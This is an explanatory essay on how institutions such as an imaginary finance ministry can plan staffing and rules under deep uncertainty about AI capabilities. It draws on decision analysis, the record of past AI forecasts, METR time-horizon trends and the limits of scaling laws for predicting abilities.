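# Planning institutions when the future capabilities of AI are uncertain

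## What is uncertain about future AI and what planners have to decide

Governments, regulators, hospitals and companies make plans that run for years, and they train staff, sign contracts and write rules to carry them out. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes these plans harder to draw up because nobody can say how much of an institution's expert work software will be able to do by the time a plan matures. Analysts in defence, water management and climate policy had developed methods for planning without a dependable forecast before today's AI systems existed. AI adds a further uncertainty, because it may come to do the analysts' own work better than they can.

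An imaginary finance ministry has to decide in 2026 how many economic analysts to train for 2032, because recruitment, postgraduate study and a few years of supervised work take about six years. These analysts will estimate tax revenue, judge bids for spending and warn ministers when a public loan looks unlikely to be repaid. If AI does most of this work by 2032, the ministry will have trained people for jobs that no longer exist in that form. If AI does not, and the ministry has halved its intake, too few people will be able to do the work or tell whether the software does it properly.

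### Whether AI overtakes the analysts, and how

The officials worry about analytic superiority, where AI does an institution's analytic work (diagnosing, forecasting, weighing evidence and options) better than the institution's best human experts. Defence writers use the phrase differently. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, uses it to mean an advantage over an adversary in gathering data, building models and using them.

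Nobody can yet tell the ministry whether it will face this condition by 2032. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the UK government have each drawn up scenarios for AI up to 2030. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD's scenarios range from a plateau to an acceleration, and that the OECD found too little evidence to rule any of them out. Even if the officials knew the ministry would face this condition, they would still not know how many analysts to train, because that depends heavily on how the change happens.

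If AI overtakes the analysts over five years, the ministry can let retirements shrink the staff and adjust each year's intake. It needs redeployment plans and legal authority to use AI estimates prepared in advance if the change happens between one budget and the next. The order in which AI takes over tasks matters at least as much as the speed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, point out that AI abilities may stay jagged, exceptional in some domains and poor in others. If AI takes over routine revenue forecasts first and contested judgements about spending last, the ministry will need fewer forecasters and more people who can make those judgements. But its junior analysts have always learned judgement by doing routine forecasts, so it will also need a new way to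 train them.

A system can beat the best analyst on average and still make a gross error in one case out of fifty. Xavier warns against mistaking excellent benchmark scores for institutional reliability, and a ministry that heeded the warning would keep human reviewers for the cases where an error would do the most harm. How many reviewers it needs depends on whether anyone can check the system's answers. Grossman and Goldman say AI became so good at writing code partly because code is easy to check. A ministry can check a forecast of next year's tax revenue within about eighteen months, but it would have to wait forty years to check a judgement that a railway will repay its cost over that period. For such long-term judgements, it would want people who can follow the reasoning, however good the software.

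The ministry's plans also depend on what AI costs and who owns it. If many suppliers sell the software cheaply, the ministry needs little more than competent purchasing. If a single foreign company owns the only system good enough, the ministry has to negotiate access, plan for losing it, and keep enough analysts to do the work without it. If the system is very expensive, the ministry would use it only for the largest decisions, and most staff would stay in their current roles.

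Even if the ministry knew when the capability would arrive, it would not know when the effects would follow. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it spreads into ordinary products, and when it measurably affects productivity and jobs. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

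### Risk and deep uncertainty

The ministry can estimate some of its unknowns from past data. For example, twenty years of personnel records show what share of trainees leave early, and officials can multiply that share by the cost of replacing a trainee to get the expected cost per trainee. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight called this kind of unknown "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for unknowns that nobody can calculate.

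*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines a harder condition called deep uncertainty. It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces in a situation interact, what probabilities to assign to the key unknowns, or how to value the possible outcomes. The ministry faces all three problems. Its advisers dispute whether more computing power will keep producing more capable systems, put very different odds on 2032, and disagree about whether a ministry with forty analysts instead of four hundred would be a success.

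*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) places deep uncertainty near the far end of a scale. Choosing a supermarket queue is near the easy end because rough probabilities are enough. Keeping an umbrella in the car is further along. The possible futures are few and familiar, and the precaution works without estimating the odds. Uncertainty becomes deep when there are too many plausible futures to plan for one by one, or when planners cannot list them at all.

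More study may not resolve this uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues grant that some evidence, such as trends in computing power and investment, is informative. But they also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. If close colleagues disagree this much, the ministry's advisers are unlikely to agree before the 2026 intake.

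Planners usually predict which future is most likely and then prepare for it, an approach called predict-then-act. This works well when the prediction is good. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, most studies of its traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and changes in ferry prices. Twenty years later the tunnel still did not carry the predicted number of passengers, and Marchau and colleagues call the consequences for the project devastating. Forecasters of AI have also been wrong, sometimes overestimating progress and sometimes underestimating it.

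The alternative is monitor-and-adapt, which means taking steps that are useful in many futures, watching for agreed signs, and changing course when they appear. It grew partly out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer models of combat. In April 1982 a British task force set sail for the Falklands, a voyage of two months, and everyone knew the forces on both sides. Colleagues who distrusted the models challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. Robert Lempert, who tells the story in Marchau and colleagues' book, thinks the sceptics should instead have asked whether the models could help the British decide which forces to send.

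The methods that came out of this debate start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it would do badly. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes how analysts do this by running a model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They want a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures, though it may be best in none. The methods also use signposts, which are events that show when an assumption behind the plan has begun to fail. Signposts come from an older RAND technique that helped the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. The ministry could run forecasting software alongside its analysts. The signpost could be the first year in which the software's revenue forecasts are more accurate than those of its best team.

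The ministry has to decide how automatically to respond. Xavier wants predefined triggers that automatically bring in stricter review or suspension. Sarma and colleagues are wary of such triggers. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were expected to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy much, partly because people dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. A result from the ministry's own forecasting is less open to that dispute than a general benchmark result. Officials could reasonably bind themselves to act on the ministry's own results and treat general benchmark results as a reason to meet and reconsider.

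This kind of planning takes money and attention. Marchau and colleagues expect it to be worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, the options are many and the system is complex. An office that has good statistics and faces a single yes-or-no choice may as well predict the outcome and act on that prediction.

### Why waiting is also a decision

Waiting for better evidence is risky because law changes more slowly than technology. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to revise a rule, and courts can take years over a single case. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. It leaves some activities under rules that fit an older technology and others under no rule. If the ministry needs a statute before an official forecast may rely on machine analysis, it has to ask for one well before 2032. Even publications that only inform governments fall behind. The *International AI Safety Report*,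 a yearly review of the evidence, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the year was over, as Sarma and colleagues note.

A faster legislature would still face the difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to steer, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify steering it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes this loss of control to the people and institutions that have adjusted to the technology and have an interest in keeping it. The ministry could lose control in the same way. If it lets its analysts go and rebuilds every procedure around one supplier,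 it may later know exactly what is wrong with that supplier but be unable to leave.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, and Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected several of them. He advised keeping a range of technical options open, and Genus and Stirling add that a system of many small units leaves more choices than one with a few very large ones. For the ministry, that would mean using two suppliers, signing short contracts and shrinking the training programme rather than closing it.

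Acting early can be just as hard to undo. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, the policy writer Dean Ball gives this as a reason he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. The bill would have fixed in law a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, and Ball thinks the threshold was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. His own change of position is an individual example of monitor-and-adapt. He had said publicly which new ability in AI models would change his mind, later found it in OpenAI's o1 model, and went on to support a successor bill, SB 53.

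Ball generally prefers "no regrets" measures, which are useful whatever the more powerful systems turn out to be. A reader replied under the essay that inaction also commits policymakers to a path, since the politics of AI may grow coarser while they wait for certainty. This is a good point, and for the ministry it would hold even if the politics did not change, because training an analyst takes six years regardless of what officials learn in the fourth year.

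### A decision table with invented numbers

Suppose the ministry has three options. It can wait and train analysts as before. It can build capacity, which means training somewhat fewer people, teaching them to test AI systems and running software alongside them. Or it can reorganise now around AI. The table gives each option's cost in millions and, in brackets, its regret, which is how much more it costs than the cheapest option in the same world. The costs are invented. "AI stalls" means progress levels off from here.

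| Option | AI stalls | AI matches experts unevenly | AI surpasses them broadly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 30 (18) | 100 (90) | 90 |
| Build capacity | 10 (10) | 12 (0) | 40 (30) | 30 |
| Reorganise now | 50 (50) | 20 (8) | 10 (0) | 50 |

If AI surpasses the experts broadly, reorganising would have cost 10, so a ministry that waited, at a cost of 100, has a regret of 90. The other regrets are calculated the same way. Minimax regret, a rule named after the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is building capacity, with a largest regret of 30, and the officials can find it without assigning probabilities. Related rules can give different answers. If the officials instead count the worlds in which an option's regret is 10 or less, building capacity and reorganising tie at two each.

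Suppose the officials trust a forecast that gives a 90 percent chance of a stall, 8 percent of uneven parity and 2 percent of broad superiority. The average cost is then 4.4 for waiting (0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 100), 10.8 for building capacity and 46.8 for reorganising, so under predict-then-act they would wait. If the probabilities were 50, 30 and 20 percent, the averages would be 29 for waiting, 16.6 for building capacity and 33 for reorganising, and they would build capacity under both methods.

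If uneven parity has a fixed probability of 8 percent and the other two worlds share the remainder, waiting is cheapest only while the probability of broad superiority is below about 11 percent. Building capacity is cheapest from there to about 53 percent, and reorganising is cheapest above that. Two advisers who put the probability of broad superiority at 15 and 45 percent therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement, since both would recommend building capacity, but two who put it at 2 and 15 percent do, because the first would recommend waiting.

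Minimax regret gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one, which is an obvious weakness. If the 90-8-2 forecast is sound, building capacity costs the ministry about 6.4 more on average than waiting, a sort of insurance premium. Comparing averages also has a weakness, because the result depends heavily on the 100 in the corner of the table. If that figure were 1,000, waiting would cost 22.4 on average even at 2 percent, and building capacity would be the better choice on average too. Sarma and colleagues record the same complaint about real arguments for early preparation: a vague mention of catastrophe can justify almost any spending, while the costs of preparing too much are diffuse and easy to overlook.

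If everyone has good reason to accept the same probabilities, the ministry should use them, and pay the premium only if it cannot survive the bad outcome. The choice of method matters most when the advisers' figures fall on both sides of 11 percent and nobody can show who is right. The officials could then justify waiting only by siding with the lower figure, but they could justify building capacity without siding with anyone.

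## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The ministry's advisers could settle their argument about 2032 if one of them had a good enough forecasting record for the others to defer to. Many people have published dated forecasts of AI progress, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability and how much revenue the companies selling it would earn. But several famous predictions overestimated how much AI would replace workers.

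### Who expected too little and who expected too much

Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with some of the most accurate known records in probability forecasting) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule for reading their forecasts is that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

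The largest misses were in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd estimated that the best AI would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. His estimates were higher than those of most of the panel. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The Millennium Prize problems are a set of math problems with a million-dollar prize on each. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on that scale in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the set, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

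Revenue forecasts were also too low, but by a smaller margin. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most concern benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done well. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

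The research group Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey about what would happen in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
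| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

These respondents forecast benchmarks much more accurately than Todd's groups did, but over a shorter period, and they already expected fast progress. Those who expected the all-capable machines by 2030 scored about as well on 2025 as those who expected them later. A good one-year record therefore gives the ministry little help in choosing between advisers who disagree about the six years to 2032.

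AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small site that grades prominent public predictions, had graded five by September and found that four were wrong. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that it would be writing 90 percent of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and a site that selects prominent predictions will tend to collect extreme ones. Hinton's forecast still deserves the ministry's attention because he advised against training more radiologists, and a hospital that followed his advice would have run short of them.

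AI has tended to do well on tests sooner than forecasters expected, but to replace people at work later than they expected. Not all of its economic effects have been late, because customers were paying for AI sooner than almost anyone expected. Early revenue is compatible with late job replacement, since customers can pay for a tool long before it replaces workers.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters most often predict AI progress by extending a measured trend, and the measurement they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. According to emptysqua.re, a blog that reviewed the original study, METR gave people up to eight hours for each task, paid them extra for speed or success, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It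 then gave AI models the same tasks. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Recent figures imply a faster rate. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published by the UK's Government Office for Science, puts the horizon at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is about a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling every 3.1 months.

December 2027 is 22 months after the second measurement. If the horizon doubles every 3.1 months, it will double 7.1 more times by then, growing about 137-fold from 12 hours to roughly 1,650 hours, or 41 weeks of full-time work. At the older rate of seven months, it will double only 3.1 times, growing about ninefold to 106 hours, or less than three weeks of work. Both rates come from METR's own measurements and differ by a factor of a little over two, but the resulting horizons differ by a factor of about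 fifteen. Nobody has shown that economic analysis follows the same path as software. If it did, the ministry would be planning either for AI that can do a junior analyst's assignment of a few weeks or for AI that can do most of a year's work.

METR has since published another measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would reach about 490 hours by December 2027, which is between the two earlier answers. Projected from February, the fast rate would have given about 90 hours for November and the slow rate about 29. The actual figure of about 40 hours is also between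 those two, but the comparison is loose because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in the meantime.

The starting point for a forecast is almost as uncertain as the rate of progress. The 12-hour figure is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy." A test can measure a model precisely only if it contains plenty of tasks the model fails, and this test had few long ones. METR (2026) had doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228.

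Cotra's own forecast is a fair example of how well careful extrapolation works. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised that figure in case recent progress was faster. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low. In November, with a month of the year left, METR reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which was her 80th percentile.

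In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which is reassuring about the trend so far, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks get barely harder for AI models between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then get steadily harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 180-fold rise began at 4 minutes, so nearly three of its 7.5 doublings fell in the range where difficulty barely increases. This is a reason to suspect that the 3.1-month doubling time overstates the future pace.

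Time horizons are also weaker evidence about work than people often assume. According to METR (2026), a horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate, not how long the AI can work on its own. Few employers would accept that success rate from an analyst. A computer can mark most of the tasks, but METR's November update included some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

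Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data from inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times longer than those OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam had to reconstruct the benchmark figures, so the ratios are approximate, but only an error of more than thirtyfold would remove the gap. Company data of this kind is a closer guide for the ministry than METR's tasks, because the ministry's work is also full of unclear instructions and missing information.

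### A group that keeps revising its dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in 2027 and exceeds human ability in general later that year. In the group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75 percent when more data came in. The scenario underestimated revenue, however, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

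At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these to mid 2028 and mid 2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had until then given such a researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

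The April change came partly from METR's newer measurements, which showed time horizons doubling faster, and partly from Kokotajlo's judgement. He had assumed that AI would need a horizon of three years, at an 80 percent success rate, to automate coding, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group acknowledged in August that nobody knows what horizon full automation would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

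The group deserves credit for publishing its reasons and grading its own predictions, which few forecasters do. But a ministry that had used the January dates to set its training intake would have had to reconsider in April and again in November, before its first trainees had finished a year.

### Why the forecasts missed

The simplest cause is growing investment, which buys more computing power for training larger models and running them for longer on each problem. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to GO-Science. Many of Epoch AI's respondents assumed that AI companies' revenue would double or triple in 2025, in line with past growth, but it grew 4.8 times. Growing revenue attracts more investment, so a forecaster who underestimates revenue will probably underestimate investment too.

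New training methods caused errors that no spending forecast would have prevented. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and its developers adjust it towards whatever earned a good score. This works best where a computer can mark the answer, which is why coding and mathematics improved fastest. OpenAI's o3 model, trained this way, raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent around the time Epoch AI's respondents were answering. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scale. On a steady logarithmic trend, a score that rises from 2 to 4 percent will later rise from 10 to 20 percent in the same amount of time, but someone who expects another two-point gain will forecast 12 percent.

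Forecasters disagree most about a third cause, AI speeding up AI research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps more, progress will be faster than any trend from before the help began. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It draws on eleven weeks inside the company, including interviews with about fifteen employees and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

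That estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Yet this assessment was the largest single reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision. Three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's figures was less than 4 percent.

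Data from inside OpenAI give sceptics some support. Naam found that the length of task that AI completes in the company's own work, at an 80 percent success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predict. These data measure what the models can do, not how fast research moves, so they do not directly contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic.

METR's results support the claim that progress at one leading company has sped up, by anywhere from a slight amount to threefold, probably mainly because of AI. They don't establish whether progress has also sped up elsewhere. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

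Forecasts can also change what they predict. Investors who believe that powerful AI is close will pay for the computers that speed up its development, while alarm about it can slow that development down. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 forecast with a call to pause or slow development, and made the forecast conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies delay their next models because of such warnings, the forecast will look wrong in 2028 even if it was sound when it was published.

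### What a planner can take from forecasts

In an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues compare expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on the growth of computing power, and extrapolations of measured trends. Estimates from all four have moved earlier over the past five years but remain far apart. Prediction markets and computing models put artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) in the 2030s. Experts in the latest large survey available to the reviewers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The same experts gave 2116 when asked when all labour would be automated. Small changes in a question's wording can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

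None of the methods has a track record in long-range AI forecasting, so nobody knows how far to trust them over a decade. Agreement among them is also less reassuring than it seems, because they rely on some of the same evidence. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both build on METR's time horizon, so a flaw in that measurement would skew both their forecasts.

The ministry can rely on the direction of the forecasts. AI will probably do more of the ministry's analysis in 2032 than it does now, beginning with work whose results someone can check. The ministry can also use the range of the forecasts to test whether its training plan would work with an AI time horizon of either 106 or 1,650 hours at the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios like these. They would add conditional questions, such as how the expected dates change if governments or companies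 invest differently. They also think yearly reviews are too slow if powerful AI could arrive in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts twice within eight months, which supports their view.

A single date should carry much less weight, and so should a very low probability. Todd gave 7 percent to a mathematical result that OpenAI announced more than a year before his deadline, and the AI Futures Project gave under 4 percent to a speed-up it now thinks is happening. Two surprises are too few to calibrate an adviser's forecasts, but they count against the adviser who puts the chance of broad superiority by 2032 at only 2 percent and would therefore wait. We can't tell from the record whether 15 or 45 percent is closer to the truth, but in the ministry's table building capacity is the better choice at either figure.

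## Predicting a model's abilities from its training: GPT-4 and after

Developers should be best placed to tell the ministry what AI will be able to do. Outside forecasters have to guess what AI companies will build next, but a developer knows how much computing power it will use to train a model and can train small versions first to see how they turn out. Developers can predict a model's average error very accurately, but they have found it much harder to work out from that number which tasks the model will be able to do.

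### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is 50 percent, the loss is 0.69, and at 90 percent it is 0.11. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

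Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, and researchers call the curve's equation a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the final loss, C is the computing power, b is a negative number, and c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. OpenAI fitted the curve to small models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company extended the curve and accurately predicted the model's final loss.

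These curves are shallow. If b were −0.05 (an invented figure), using 10,000 times as much computing power would reduce the loss above c by 37 percent. A finance ministry can't tell from that reduction whether the model will be able to assess a public loan.

OpenAI also predicted something closer to an ability, how often GPT-4 would write working code for short programming problems from a test called HumanEval. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. They were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

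The method could predict how much more often GPT-4 would succeed at tasks that small models occasionally managed, but not which tasks GPT-4 would do that small models never did, a limitation that matters a great deal to planners. A trend can't be fitted to scores that are all zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the series could solve at least once in many attempts.

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, the previous model, by very different amounts on different exams, so a single measure of improvement is a poor guide to particular abilities. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10 percent and GPT-4 in the top 10 percent. On the Advanced Placement exams for American high-school students, which are scored from 1 to 5, calculus rose from 1 to 4 while English Language stayed at 2. GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition,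 but scored twice as high on the AMC 12, which is for older students.

OpenAI gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. In this task, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a man accepts a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10, and he wins. He still made a bad decision, because the bet loses $89 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model is first given worked examples in which good bets always won and bad bets always lost. The examples are correct but misleading, because a model can match them all using only the result.

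GPT-4 did much better on this task, although larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, possibly because they followed the misleading pattern more confidently. Anyone extending that earlier trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still. This ability matters to the ministry because officials who review public loans have to tell a sound decision from a lucky one.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

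Many other abilities seemed to arrive without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed dozens of "emergent" abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic even as the computing power used to train them grew by several orders of magnitude, until a version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did far better. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much computing power to make a similar jump.

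Developers have misjudged these jumps too. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, after training with about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3.

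Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes L steps and earns credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. An answer that needs 50 correct steps gives these figures:

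| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |

Accuracy per step rises by nine percentage points, but the chance of a fully correct answer rises more than a hundredfold. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. If a model has a 0.5 percent chance of answering each question correctly, it has about a 60 percent chance of getting no correct answers on a 100-question test, which would make the ability seem to be missing.

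Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the scores for the same answers rose smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 percent of the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests.

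The explanation is convincing for arithmetic but may not cover every case. Wei and colleagues had already considered it and thought it incomplete because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is not a long chain of steps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves accept that models may have some truly emergent abilities.

The jump matters to the ministry even if the underlying progress is smooth, because the ministry also needs the whole answer to be right. If a loan assessment has 50 steps and an error in any of them could reverse the recommendation, then software that is 95 percent accurate per step will make such an error in about twelve assessments out of thirteen, and officials would be sensible to keep their analysts. At 99 percent, most assessments are right, and checking them may be cheaper than writing them. The ministry's need for junior analysts could therefore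 fall steeply when the software's accuracy per step rises by four percentage points.

Officials would get earlier warning if they graded the software's individual steps as well as its finished assessments. A rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 percent per step is easy to see, whereas a rise from 0.5 to 7.7 percent in the share of finished assessments that are correct still looks like failure.

### What researchers can predict now

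Gentler scoring has not solved the problem for multiple-choice tests, which are widely used. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation from loss to test score in five families of models. They started with the probability a model gives to the correct answer among all the text it could produce. On a typical test, this probability correlated strongly with computing power for about 90 percent of the questions. When they compared the correct answer with only the wrong options listed in the question, that share fell to about 40 percent. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

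Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20 to 30 percent but raises the probability of one wrong option from 10 to 35 percent. It now chooses the wrong option, even though it has improved on the correct answer. A forecaster would have to predict both probabilities, and the scaling law for overall loss can't be used to predict either.

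Newer work has made more progress on existing tests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts scores on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget, without first predicting loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. It also worked on tasks and model families absent from its training data.

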